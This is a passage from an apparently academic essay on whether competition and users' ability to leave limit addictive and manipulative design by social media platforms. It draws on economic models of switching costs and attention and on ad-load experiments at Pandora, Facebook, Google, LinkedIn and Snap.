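But they also warn that markets seldom match the model closely, and a free feed fits it less well than most products. With a cost per user close to zero, the first-year price in the example would have to be about −4, and few services pay people to join. Farrell and Klemperer note that very low introductory prices can attract customers who leave when the offer ends, which is a particular problem when the price would have to be negative. A platform can compensate new users in other ways, such as a good service with hardly any ads, but it can also spend the money on marketing, which doesn't benefit them. In the weekly example, a user whom the platform can make dependent is worth 200 and an honestly treated one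 91, so competing platforms would spend up to 109 more to acquire that user, but the model doesn't guarantee that the user receives the 109.

Where there are network effects, the bargain may also go mainly to early adopters. Firms offer them the best terms because they decide which network wins, and people who join later face a market that has already settled. Facebook, for example, was uncluttered when its first student users joined, and carried more ads by the time younger users did.

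Even perfect competition can return to users only what the firm expects to earn from them. In the two-year example, the firm gains exactly the 4 that the customer overpays. But manipulation can harm a user by more than the firm gains. Another hour of videos after midnight might earn a platform a few cents and do far more harm than that to a nurse with an early shift. If competing platforms gave back every cent they expected to make from her, she would still be worse off.

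The US Supreme Court considered whether buyers can foresee such costs in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), which Rosenquist and colleagues discuss. Kodak argued that it couldn't overcharge for copier parts and repairs, because buyers would compare the total cost over a machine's lifetime and buy a rival's machine instead. The Court rejected the argument because much of the information was difficult or impossible to get at the time of purchase. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, objecting to basing antitrust law on irrational consumers.

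Rosenquist and colleagues point out that Kodak's customers included businesses with purchasing managers. A fourteen-year-old who installs an app, by contrast, has no way to estimate how it will affect her sleep. If she can't foresee the harm, a platform that avoids it has no advantage when she chooses. A platform that charges a subscription so that it can avoid the harm may look worse, because it seems to charge for something others give away.

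### Models in which switching costs lower prices

Economists also disagree about whether switching costs raise prices at all. A firm that charges everyone the same price, as a shop does, can raise it to exploit loyal customers or lower it to attract new ones, but then the loyal customers pay less too. Farrell and Klemperer thought the incentive to exploit would usually be stronger. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) challenged this, using a model in which some customers do switch, fitted to data on packaged goods that people buy often. In that model, adding switching costs could lower prices in the long run.

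Later theoretical work mostly found that this result holds only under certain conditions. In *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices* (2008), Cabral argued that it is fairly general as long as switching costs are low. In *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, he found that switching costs make competitive markets more competitive and uncompetitive ones less so. He counted a market as competitive if it had two nearly equal sellers or if its sellers had a very high discount factor. Fabra and Garcia concluded in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* that switching costs should worry regulators only in concentrated markets.

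American businesses used to lose their toll-free numbers when they changed telephone companies. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* finds that when new rules let them keep the numbers, AT&T and MCI cut their prices, most of all on large contracts, where customers had probably been most locked in. Lower switching costs made competition stronger in that market.

Cabral's condition about the discount factor seriously challenges critics of the platforms, because a seller with a very high discount factor is a long-horizon optimizer. If his result applied to feeds, more patient platforms would compete harder and users would benefit. Fewer ads would be the equivalent of a lower price, and new apps do often start with few ads.

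But feeds differ from groceries in ways that weaken the result. A personalized service can tell new users from old ones, and Farrell and Klemperer find the pattern of bargains and ripoffs clearest when sellers can do this. A platform can show a newcomer few ads and a ten-year user many, so competition for the newcomer does little to help the ten-year user. Network effects also tend to produce concentrated markets, the kind that worries Fabra and Garcia.

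The models also assume that firms win future customers by charging less. According to *Re-examining the effects of switching costs*, a firm's incentive to lock consumers in far outweighs a consumer's incentive to avoid it, and in its model this generally makes markets more competitive in the long run. A cereal maker locks people in by selling them cheap cereal. A platform can use streaks and notifications instead, and a more patient platform has more reason to spend money on these features. If users don't see how the features will harm them, competition gives a platform no reason to limit them.

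Rosenquist and colleagues still favor more competition. They expect that with more firms in the market, some would offer safer services to attract worried parents. They concede that rivals might instead start a "race to the bottom" and compete to hold users' attention for as long as possible.

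## The view that competition for attention can make manipulation worse

The "race to the bottom" that worries Rosenquist and colleagues contradicts a standard argument for markets. In *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022) test the conventional view that rival firms have to give users what they want because users can leave. In the textbook example, two shops sell the same product, and either can win all the customers by charging a penny less, so the price falls until neither makes a profit. If feeds worked the same way, a second app like TikTok would make the first one treat its users better.

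But competition also gives a platform a reason to take users' time from its rivals. Instagram can't sell advertisers the time that users spend on TikTok, so it gains from any feature that gets them to spend that time on Instagram instead, even one that makes Instagram less pleasant to use.

### A game between addictive platforms

The economists Ichihashi and Kim (2022) put both effects into one model in *Addictive Platforms*. Each platform first chooses how addictive to make its service, a number *d* of zero or more. The user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, if any, and then divides her time among them. The services are free, and each platform earns revenue in proportion to the time she spends on it.

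A user who spends time *a* on a service with addictiveness *d* gets a benefit u(a, d). Her payoff is the sum of these benefits across services minus a loss, such as missed sleep or work, that depends on her total time online. She may also have a fixed limit on her time. Ichihashi and Kim assume that each extra minute on a service adds to the benefit, but by less than the minute before. They also assume that a higher *d* lowers the benefit from any given amount of time but raises the value of an extra minute.

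One formula that meets these conditions, and that they use as an example, is

u(a, d) = 1 − e^(−(a − d))

Suppose *a* is measured in hours. When *d* is 0, the user's first quarter of an hour on a service is worth 0.22 to her, and further time is then worth 0.78 an hour. When *d* is 0.05, the first quarter of an hour is worth only 0.18, but further time is then worth 0.82 an hour. She would therefore rather join the less addictive service, but if she joins both, she spends more time on the more addictive one.

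Ichihashi and Kim give two reasons why a service might be both worse and harder to put down. The first is habit. After some weeks, a user needs more time on the service to get the same satisfaction, and the more addictive the service, the more time she needs. She considers the long run when deciding whether to join, but each evening she considers only that evening when deciding how long to use it. The second is personal data. A platform that demands a lot of data at sign-up is less attractive to join, but it can use that data to personalize the feed and make each minute more rewarding.

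### Why scarce time changes the result

Competition gives platforms a reason to make their services less addictive, because a user can refuse a bad service and spend the time on another. It also gives them a reason to make their services more addictive, because a more addictive service takes users' time from its rivals. Which effect is stronger depends on how much time users have to spare.

Suppose a user has half an hour a day, gets the benefit in the formula from each service, and has a cost of time equal to 0.25 times the square of her total hours. A single platform gets the full half hour even if *d* is 0, so it has nothing to gain from addictive features.

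If two platforms both set *d* to 0, each gets 15 minutes of the user's half hour. If one raises *d* to 0.05, it gets 16.5 minutes and the other gets 13.5. The other platform then has the same reason to raise its own *d*, and once it does, each is back to 15 minutes and both services are worse for the user. They stop at about 0.05, because beyond that she would do better to drop one platform and spend the whole half hour on the other.

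Now suppose she has no fixed limit. A single platform gets more of her time whenever it raises *d*, and she has no other service to turn to, so it raises *d* to about 0.75, where joining is barely worthwhile. Two rivals can raise *d* only to 0.20, because she would drop one of them if it went higher.

| Time available | Who runs the services | Addictiveness | Hours used | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
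| Half an hour | One platform | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Half an hour | Two rival platforms | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Half an hour | One owner of both platforms | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| No limit | One platform | 0.75 | 1.24 | 0 |
| No limit | Two rival platforms | 0.20 | 1.29 | 0.30 |
| No limit | One owner of both platforms | 0.42 | 1.46 | 0 |

The rows with a single owner, who makes the user take both services or neither, separate the effect of rivalry from the benefit of having a second service. A merger of the two platforms would make the user better off when time is short, but it would eliminate everything she gains from them when time is plentiful.

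Ichihashi and Kim prove that competition harms users when their time is scarce enough and doesn't harm them when it is plentiful enough, but they leave the cases in between open. Their numerical example is less favorable to competition than the one above because it assumes that each hour online is an equal burden to the user, however many she has already spent. When she has plenty of time, dropping one service therefore doesn't make an hour on the other less of a burden, so each platform behaves like a monopolist and the user gets no net benefit.

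Two further results are worse for the optimistic view. Users with a given amount of time are worse off under competition once there are enough platforms, as long as the first moments on each service are valuable enough. And if addictive features are expensive enough to build, competition makes services more addictive no matter how much time users have. The platforms also lose in that case, and each would earn more if all agreed to cap addictiveness.

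Ichihashi and Kim compare competition for attention to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture overgraze it because each gains from adding one more cow. They note that a user, unlike a pasture, can refuse to take part. The comparison shows a gap in Clegg's argument. A firm that wants to keep its users for twenty years would welcome a cap on all platforms, but if it holds back alone, it loses users' time to its rivals, as Instagram does in the example from Calvano and colleagues.

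### Limiting use and charging for it

Ichihashi and Kim also use the model to test two remedies. One is a limit on how long people can spend online. In the example without a time limit, adding a daily cap of 51 minutes, the time the user would choose on a single service with no addictive features, reduces a single platform's *d* from 0.75 to 0 and raises her payoff from 0 to 0.39. The cap helps her less when there are two rivals. Their *d* falls from 0.20 to 0.13, and her payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.33, because they still compete over how she divides the 51 minutes. Ichihashi and Kim prove that no cap on total time can reduce the rivals' *d* to zero.

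If the user could instead spend at most 34 minutes on each service, neither could take time from the other, so both would set *d* to 0 and her payoff would be 0.54. Separate caps therefore work better in this model than one overall cap. But people wouldn't adopt even the overall cap on their own, because one person's restraint doesn't change how a platform designs its service. They would all have to accept it together.

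The other remedy is to charge people for joining. A platform whose income doesn't depend on how long people stay has no reason to use addictive features, so it sets *d* to 0 and charges for the better service. Ichihashi and Kim give Netflix and YouTube Premium as examples of services without advertising. If there is only one platform, users gain nothing, because it charges them the full amount the service is worth to them.

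Even with two rivals, users can be worse off with paid services than with free ones. In the half-hour example, each platform would charge 0.05 and the user's payoff would be 0.28, compared with 0.30 when both are free and slightly addictive. Dropping one service is a stronger threat when the other is addictive, because extra time on the other is worth more to her, so free platforms have to leave her a higher payoff. Ichihashi and Kim prove this for users whose total time is fixed, and the difference in the example is small. They also ignore how annoying the ads on the free services might be.

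### What the user in the model knows

Ichihashi and Kim assume that the user sees how addictive each service is before she joins and correctly predicts how she will behave afterwards. Nobody deceives her, so the addictive features in the model are not manipulation. Ichihashi and Kim say their model suits people who know they are susceptible and may stay away for that reason.

Suppose instead that users can't see *d* when they sign up. They could no longer refuse the more addictive service in advance, which is the only thing that holds *d* down, but platforms would still gain by taking users' time from each other. Ichihashi and Kim don't analyze this case, so they may understate the harm from competition when addictive features are hidden. Users might still discover the problem and leave, and how soon they did would matter as much here as in the weekly calculation.

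The model is also nearly static. Platforms choose *d* once, so their patience doesn't matter, and a user can't leave for a month and return. The one representative user has no friends on the service and no switching costs. The result also depends on multi-homing, meaning that users can join several platforms. If they could join only one, rivals would compete for that single choice and set *d* to 0. People who have five apps on their phones are much closer to the model's main case.

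### Platforms that learn from their users

Jagadeesan and fellow computer scientists study platforms that compete on how well they learn what users like. They model each platform as a program facing a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The program repeatedly chooses among options, gets feedback on how much users like each choice, and must balance trying unfamiliar options against repeating those that have worked.

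Two platforms each commit to a learning method. Every user then chooses one platform and stays with it throughout. A user's payoff is the total value of the recommendations they receive, and a platform's payoff is the number of users it attracts.

If there is only one user, the conventional view is right. A platform that uses anything less than the best method loses that user to a rival that does better, so the user gets the best result that one person's data allows.

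When there are many users, each platform also learns from all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best method is worth 60 to a person who is alone on a platform and 90 to each person when everyone is there. An established platform uses a sloppy method that is worth only 65 to each person, even with everyone's data. Nobody will leave on their own, because a newcomer can offer a lone user at most 60, but if everyone moved together to a platform with the best method, they would each get 90. This is another of the collective switching costs that Farrell and Klemperer described, and here it comes from data, even though the users have no wish to talk to each other.

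Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that competition can produce any value from 60 to 90 but none below 60. The outcome depends partly on history. A platform that opens slightly earlier and gets all the users can keep them even with the worst result in the range.

Regulators have considered making platforms share their data so that a newcomer would start with the same knowledge. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that this doesn't fully solve the problem. Platforms can only learn about unfamiliar items by showing them to someone, and some of those items will turn out to be bad. When platforms pool their data, each user would rather use a platform that avoids this risk and benefit from what users elsewhere try, so platforms explore too little. In one setting with a safe option and a risky one, sharing produces a single symmetric outcome, which is better than the worst outcome without sharing but worse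 than the best.

The platforms in this model don't manipulate anyone. Users' tastes are fixed, and the value of a recommendation is its true worth to the user. The platforms differ only in how well they learn. Users can't switch platforms after choosing one. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue informally that switching would change little if platforms shared data, but they leave open what would happen if platforms didn't.

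The model still bears on manipulation because it shows how much less a large platform needs to give people than it could. If it could give them 90 but needs to give them only 60, it can use the difference for something else. Jagadeesan and colleagues mention that advertising revenue could pull a platform towards the bottom of the range if it conflicts with what users want. Manipulating users would be another way to use the difference.

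### Users who misjudge their own behavior

The users in both models know what they are getting. When customers don't, economists have found that competition can fail to protect them, even in ordinary markets with many sellers. *Competing for Consumers with Self‐Control Problems* describes DellaVigna and Malmendier's 2004 finding that, if customers have self-control problems, a business such as a health club does best by charging less for each visit than the visit costs it and making up the money with a high joining fee. This holds under both monopoly and perfect competition, so competition can take away the club's profit without removing the pricing that exploits its customers.

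Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why an honest competitor may not win those customers over by telling them about the trick. Carl Shapiro, whose work on reputation supports the optimistic view, had argued in 1995 that this could work for equipment that needs expensive parts or repairs. A manufacturer could raise the price of the machine, cut the price of what buyers need later, and tell them that the total was lower.

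In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a room costs Hilton $100 to provide, and guests who don't think about extras spend another $20 on things like parking and phone calls, which cost Hilton nothing. Competition brings the price of the room down to $80. A rival chain called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras, and runs advertisements warning people about Hilton's charges. A guest who learns this can still stay at Hilton and avoid the extras by, for example, using her own phone, at an inconvenience worth $10. Hilton then costs her $90, including the inconvenience, so she stays there. Transparent's advertisements teach Hilton's guests about the extras without winning any of them over, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

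Even when some customers are informed, hiding the extra charges can survive in a competitive market if the share of naive customers exceeds the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, which is one half in this example. If three quarters of guests are naive, the room costs $85. Naive guests pay $105, informed guests pay the equivalent of $95, and an honest hotel would have to charge $100. The naive guests subsidize the informed ones, who therefore have no reason to switch to the honest hotel.

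Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that many buyers are in the naive group. Only 3 percent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer, and half of the people in a British survey had no idea what their own bank charged for common services.

A free app has no extra charges, but the hours people didn't mean to spend on it are analogous to them. A gentler app could teach people to turn off notifications and use a timer. But those who learned would then have a better time on the original app, where their friends are, while the ads watched by people who scroll until two in the morning would still fund it.

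Learning can break this equilibrium. In an extension of the model, naive customers eventually notice the extra charges. Suppose each customer makes ten decisions about extras over the whole relationship. If naive customers learn after eight decisions, the hidden charges survive when more than 62.5 percent of customers are naive. If they learn after five, more than 100 percent would have to be naive, which is impossible. But Gabaix and Laibson warn that new customers keep arriving, that people forget, and that firms invent new ways to hide charges. The last point is especially relevant to a feed that changes every week.

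### Leaving next month

*Procrastination Markets* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2021) examines people who know they should switch but keep putting it off. These people give less weight to anything that happens later than to effort today, and wrongly believe they won't feel this way next time.

Suppose that switching takes a user an evening's effort, which she would pay $60 to avoid, and that she gives future losses and effort 75 percent of their full weight. Her current provider charges her $20 a month too much, and she can switch every month. Switching now takes $60 of effort. If she waits a month, she expects to lose $20 and then spend the $60 of effort, which at 75 percent weight also feels like $60. So she has no reason to act today. The same is true next month, and by the end of the year she has overpaid by $240.

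More offers make this worse. If she got only one chance a year to switch, the provider could overcharge her by at most $80 a year before she took it. If she got one every week, putting it off would never seem to mean waiting more than a few days, and the provider could overcharge her by $20 a week, or about $1,040 a year, if nothing capped its price. Heidhues and colleagues call this a "competition paradox", because more firms or more marketing give her more chances to switch, which makes each chance easier to pass up.

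The paradox also weakens the competition for new customers that defenders of platforms rely on. A person who expects to move to a better deal soon doesn't care much which firm she starts with, so a slightly better first offer wins few customers and firms have little reason to make one. Heidhues and colleagues deliberately built a model in which competition fails completely, and they say it would be weak but not absent in some natural variants.

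They had credit cards, electricity and subscriptions in mind, but trying a rival to a free app takes only a minute. People are more likely to put off closing the old account or deleting the app. A student who means to delete TikTok after her exams can install something calmer tonight and keep both. She then divides the same evening between two services, and Ichihashi and Kim find that competition in this situation can make both more addictive.

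### When rivalry does help

Ichihashi and Kim's model supports the optimistic view when users have plenty of time and find each additional hour online more burdensome than the last. It also supports that view, however much time users have, if the feature that holds their attention makes the service better. In an appendix, a higher *d* raises both the value of joining and the value of the next minute, as a better choice of videos might. Competing platforms then choose a higher *d* than a single owner would, and users gain. A recommender rewarded for time spent earns the same reward whether a video holds users because it is better or because it is more compulsive, so adding a rival doesn't determine which kind it learns to show.

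In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, competition works when users gain little from other people's data. Users who care only about the next recommendation gain nothing from it, because no one else's data can arrive in time to improve that recommendation. Competition therefore serves these users perfectly, but users who care about the long run can end up with a mediocre platform.

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, an honest rival does best when naive customers are few or learn quickly, or when the extra charges are hard to avoid. If avoiding Hilton's extras cost a guest $25 in inconvenience, she would gain nothing from knowing about them and might as well stay at Transparent. Similarly, someone who can use a manipulative feed in moderation has little reason to leave it for a gentler one. A gentler app may therefore find its market among the people who were most dependent on its rival and have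 learned that they can't use it in moderation.

Procrastination is harder for competition to overcome. Making switching easier reduces how much a firm can take, but Heidhues and colleagues point out that earlier attempts to make it very easy haven't led many people to switch. They suspect that consumers' behavior is so hard to change that some markets may need rules to protect people who never get around to leaving.

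## Do users notice a worse service and use it less?

The argument from exit assumes that people eventually use a service less when it gets worse. Advertising experiments are the cleanest way to test this, because most people would rather have fewer ads, researchers can count the ads, and a firm can raise the ad load for a random group of users only. Any later difference between that group and other users is then an effect of the added ads. Economists usually report this effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in use caused by a 1 percent change in ad load.

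### Pandora's listeners

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed of these tests, which Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran between June 2014 and April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1 percent of listeners, were scheduled to hear three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another 10 percent stayed on the normal schedule of four breaks. Almost 35 million people took part, and each stayed in the same group for up to 21 months. Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser for every slot, so the groups differed less than planned, from 2.7 ads an hour in the lowest group to about 5.0 in the highest.

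By the final month, each additional ad per hour had cut listening time by 2.1 percent. The elasticity was about −0.07, so 10 percent more ads meant 0.7 percent less listening. In the first month it was only about −0.02, and the effect kept growing until listeners had been at their ad load for 12 to 15 months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that in a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, listening also took more than a year to settle.

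In the final month, about 18 percent of the lost hours came from shorter listening on the days when people used Pandora, 42 percent from fewer such days, and 40 percent from people who no longer listened at all. A system that measured only session length would therefore have missed more than four fifths of the lost hours. Goli and colleagues suggest that outside events, such as the length of a commute, often determine how long a session lasts. Some listeners avoided the ads by paying $4.99 a month for Pandora's ad-free version.

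The losses were small compared with what Pandora stood to gain. The group with the most ads heard 84 percent more of them per hour than the group with the fewest and listened about 4.5 percent less, so it heard roughly 75 percent more ads in total. If advertisers paid the same price for each ad, the loss of users was far too small to make the heavier load unprofitable.

Without a random experiment, Pandora would have reached a very different estimate. Goli and colleagues applied several standard statistical methods to the listeners whose ads had not changed, and the estimated effect of one more ad per hour ranged from −3.5 to −11.5 percent. One reason is that Pandora limits how often a person hears the same ad, so people who listen all day run out of ads and hear fewer per hour. In a naive comparison, the low ad load then appears to cause the long listening hours. The same problem may affect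 older studies of television, one of which put the elasticity at about 2.5.

### Tests that end too soon

Few firms wait 21 months for a result. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on how companies run long experiments, reports that practitioners struggle to find a better predictor of a long-run result than the same measure taken over a short period. But they mostly judge a prediction by whether it gets the direction right. Pandora's first-month result had the right direction, but its size was off by a factor of three. The direction shows whether a change annoys people, but a firm also needs the size to tell whether the annoyance costs more than the change earns.

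A firm may value revenue ten years away, but if it tests each change for a month and assumes that users have finished reacting by then, it will miss about two-thirds of the loss. So will a recommender that learns from a few weeks of data. Either would treat users worse than its own long-run goals justify.

LinkedIn found a different pattern over three months. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile feed from three to nine, with about a million members in each setting. The normal gap was six. More ads raised revenue and immediately reduced the total number of interactions with the feed, which then showed no measurable further change.

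However, the number of different people who interacted with the feed kept changing. The team attributes this to members who visited monthly or less, who took longer to react because they saw the feed less often. Daily and weekly visitors produce most of the interactions, so the others barely affect the total. A platform that tracks total engagement could therefore lose its occasional users without noticing, although losing them would also do it little harm. The team does not say how large these effects were, and most of the long-run changes had not leveled off when it reported them.

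### People who stay and stop looking

Google's users responded to changes in its ads without leaving. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), who worked on Google's search ads, explain how they measured this response. Showing more ads gives people more to click on, and this immediate effect hides any slower change in their habits. So the team gave one group of users a changed set of ads, usually for about three months, and then put that group and an untouched one back on the same ads. Any remaining difference came from what people had learned.

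To track the learning as it happened, the team also picked a new second group every day. These people saw the changed ads that day but had seen normal ones before, so on any given day the two groups differed only in the ads they had seen previously. LinkedIn's team later borrowed this design.

In the Google experiments, people's willingness to click on ads gradually settled at a higher or lower level, depending on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked and the pages those ads led to, according to the team's paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015). Someone who clicks on three useless ads for running shoes is less likely to try a fourth. Google calls this decline ads blindness. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to put more weight on whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years, and Hohnhold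 and colleagues say this cut benefited both users and the business.

This is the best example of a long horizon improving how a firm treats its users, because short tests had favored more ads. But the experiments measured clicks on ads, so they don't show that people searched less or switched to another search engine. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the paper, lists lower retention as another effect, but the team's own summary covers only users' willingness to click. Ignoring ads hurts Google because advertisers pay for clicks, but it protects users only against bad ads. It doesn't help against a feed that keeps people watching with ordinary videos, because those videos are what they came for.

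### Facebook with almost no ads

In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on Facebook without the company's help. They recruited 1,810 American users to install a browser extension. The extension recorded normal use for six weeks, then hid nearly all ads for 413 users and changed nothing for another 414. In the first group, ads fell from about 13 percent of what users saw to about 2 percent, an estimated reduction of 82 percent compared with the second group.

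Over the next six weeks, people without ads spent about 6 percent more time on Facebook and saw 9 percent more posts and comments. The increase in time was not statistically significant in the team's preregistered analysis, but it was in two others that reduce the influence of extreme users. The elasticity was −0.07, or −0.16 in one of the other two analyses. There was little sign that the extra minutes came from X, Reddit, YouTube or other social media. Hiding the ads made no detectable difference to how much money people said they would need to give up Facebook for four weeks.

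The sample probably leans towards people who don't mind ads, because everyone in it had responded to a Facebook ad. Recruiting this way ensured that nobody was already using an ad blocker. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used Facebook on their phones still saw ads there.

Facebook's own experiment avoids these problems because the company has kept a small random group of users free of ads in their feeds since 2013. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), four of whom work at Facebook's parent company, Meta, used this experiment for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. They offered 53,083 people, some with ads and some without, payments to deactivate Facebook, and found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued the service. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report the elasticity of time spent as 0.094, omitting the minus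 sign.

The percentages below apply each elasticity to a 10 percent rise in ad load.

| Experiment | Time with the changed ad load | Change in time spent if ads rise 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Pandora, first month | 1 month | −0.2% |
| Pandora, final month | up to 21 months | −0.7% |
| Facebook, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 6 weeks | −0.7% (−1.6% in one alternative) |
| Facebook, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | up to 9 years | −0.9% |

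### The same elasticity on different services

These figures look surprisingly similar, given that a Pandora listener can get music elsewhere, whereas a Facebook user's friends may not be on another platform. But elasticity to ad load is a poor measure of how people respond to a loss of quality, because ads take up very different shares of the two services.

If a radio ad lasts 30 seconds, one more ad an hour takes away less than 1 percent of the music. Pandora's listeners responded by listening 2.1 percent less, or about 2.5 percent less for each 1 percent of the music they lost. On Facebook, someone who scrolled past 100 items saw about 86 posts and 14 ads before most of the ads disappeared, and 98 posts and 2 ads afterwards. People responded to this 14 percent increase in posts by spending 6 percent more time on Facebook, or about 0.4 percent more for each 1 percent gained.

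By this rough measure, Pandora's listeners were about six times as sensitive. The true gap is probably smaller, because people flick past an ad faster than they read a post, so hiding the ads gained them less than 14 percent. Being able to flick past ads may also explain part of the gap, since a radio ad stops the song and the listener has to sit through it. Yan and colleagues similarly guessed that the ads in their own service's feed intrude less than audio ads.

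Whether people find the ads useful also matters. Goli and colleagues cite one study in which a restaurant-search website showed slightly fewer ads and use did not change, and another in which people used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent. Someone looking for a plumber on a Sunday may welcome an ad from one who is open. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* describes natural experiments covering 10 million people on Yahoo's front page. People who had seen intrusive ads there produced up to 6 percent less traffic, and the reduction continued over sixty days. This is more than Pandora lost by giving one group nearly twice as many ads as another, which suggests that how irritating ads are can matter more than how many there are.

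Ease of switching should also matter. The comparison between Pandora and Facebook is consistent with this, but the two services differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much of the gap ease of switching explains.

### Fewer ads for the people who would leave

Elasticities also vary widely between people, and platforms can act on the differences. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that about two thirds of the variation in how many ads people saw in their Facebook feeds came from lasting differences between users. Ad load averaged about 13 percent, but it was nearly 2 percentage points lower for users whose characteristics predicted a stronger reaction to ads. People with more Facebook friends also saw fewer ads, which makes sense if the company wants to keep users whom others come to see.

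Other companies are open about doing this. Snap, which owns Snapchat, withholds particular kinds of ads from some users and measures how much more they use the app. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework and Its Applications* (2025) explains how Snap then estimates every user's sensitivity to ads by running 18 models each week on hundreds of millions of people. Snap uses these estimates to decide which ad to show, partly to keep people using the app and so earn more in the long term.

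Snap's system fits the argument that the freedom to leave protects users, since a firm that looks ahead protects the users it might lose. But it protects only those users. If a student would delete the app after a week of heavy ads and her grandfather would put up with them for years, a firm using a system like this has reason to show the ads to him. The same method could be applied beyond advertising, so a platform that could predict who leaves after a bad experience could give the worst experiences to everyone else with little effect on its overall retention.

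### Perhaps the ads do little harm

A more reassuring explanation for all these small numbers is that ads do users little harm, since an economist would expect a strong reaction only to a large loss. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reach this view. They argue that advertising is an efficient way to fund a platform because users mind giving it their attention much less than they mind paying money. In their simulations, a Facebook that charged a subscription would make about the same profit but leave users worse off, and only about 17 percent of people would pay for an ad-free version if offered one. The simulations hold the quality of posts constant, so they leave out any effect that selling ads has on what a platform recommends.

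The payments people ask for to give up Facebook are the strongest evidence here because, unlike time spent, they don't depend on what people do out of habit. If ads made Facebook much worse, people who see them should ask for less than people who don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in the 2024 version of their study, put the median value of Facebook at $31.95 a month. Their sample was large enough to reject a median cost of ads above 10 percent of that. They add that ads might annoy people but also have offsetting benefits, such as helping them find products.

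The study couldn't rule out a cost of $3 a month, which would still be about $36 a year per person. Users may also have adapted, since Google's experiments suggest that people who have learned to ignore ads no longer suffer much from them. And the question measures what Facebook is worth compared with going without it for a while, which users could dislike whether or not Facebook has ads. Even so, a large cost should have produced a gap between the groups, and none appeared.

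If ads really do Facebook's users little harm, the low elasticity doesn't help critics show that people will tolerate anything, or help defenders show that users would punish real harm. Pandora's experiment gives defenders stronger evidence, because people there reacted to a small loss, though it took them a year.

### Mild and aggressive tricks

Deceptive interface design, often called "dark patterns", is closer to manipulation than ads are, because users can see that an ad is an ad. Examples include a cancel button in pale gray or a form that repeats a question until the user gives in. In their 2021 paper *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested how people react to dark patterns of different strengths.

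In one experiment, researchers led American adults taking an online survey to believe they could sign up for an identity-theft protection plan of dubious value. One group had a plain choice between accepting and declining, and about 11 percent accepted. A second group saw a mild version that marked accepting as recommended and added extra steps to declining, and about 26 percent accepted. A third group saw an aggressive version that also made people who tried to decline sit through more screens, and about 42 percent accepted.

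The aggressive version provoked a strong backlash, leaving people in a worse mood and more likely to abandon the survey. The mild version did not, though it more than doubled the number who signed up. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild version than better educated people.

A firm that wants to keep its customers would therefore avoid the aggressive version but might well use the mild one, so users' freedom to leave limits manipulation but still allows some. However, the survey tested only a single encounter and didn't follow participants over the next few months. People who discovered an unwanted charge on a later bank statement might have been much angrier than they were on the day.

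### From ads to manipulation

Anyone can notice a heavier ad load, but Pandora's listeners still took more than a year to respond fully. People should be slower to respond to covert manipulation. Pandora's engineers phased in the new ad loads over six weeks in case listeners found a sudden change jarring. A recommender can change a feed just as gradually, so users may respond less strongly to manipulation than they did to ads in the experiments.

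One part of the Facebook experiment complicates this. For another group, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues kept the number and position of the ads the same but replaced many of them with ads Facebook had chosen for other people, without notifying users of the change. After six weeks, these users were using Facebook as much as before. Over nineteen weeks, however, they spent 13 percent less time there than the comparison group, or about 1.7 minutes less a day, and the decline was concentrated among heavy users. So people can react to a less relevant feed without being told what changed.

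The result is a little odd, since showing people the wrong ads had a bigger effect than removing nearly all of them. The groups were small, and up to half of the participants had dropped out by the nineteenth week, in similar proportions across the groups. At six weeks, before use had fallen, the team asked people how much money they would need to give up Facebook. It did not ask again later, so its finding that worse ads left this amount unchanged is weak evidence about the later period.

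YouTube offers a similar example involving recommendations rather than ads, in which viewers responded to a change that few of them could have described. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that a test of a more varied home page increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and that the effect grew over more than four months.

Irrelevant ads and repetitive home pages make a service duller, so people gradually use it less even if they notice nothing in particular. Manipulation that builds a habit may instead raise use, so the firm sees no drop. Even with ads, use can be a misleading measure of quality. In an experiment on search ads in an app store, *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) found that heavier ad loads lowered daily engagement by up to about 2 percent but raised searches per user by up to about 3 percent. One possible reason is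 that people had to search again because ads had pushed down the app they wanted. A system trained to increase searches would have been rewarded for this increase.

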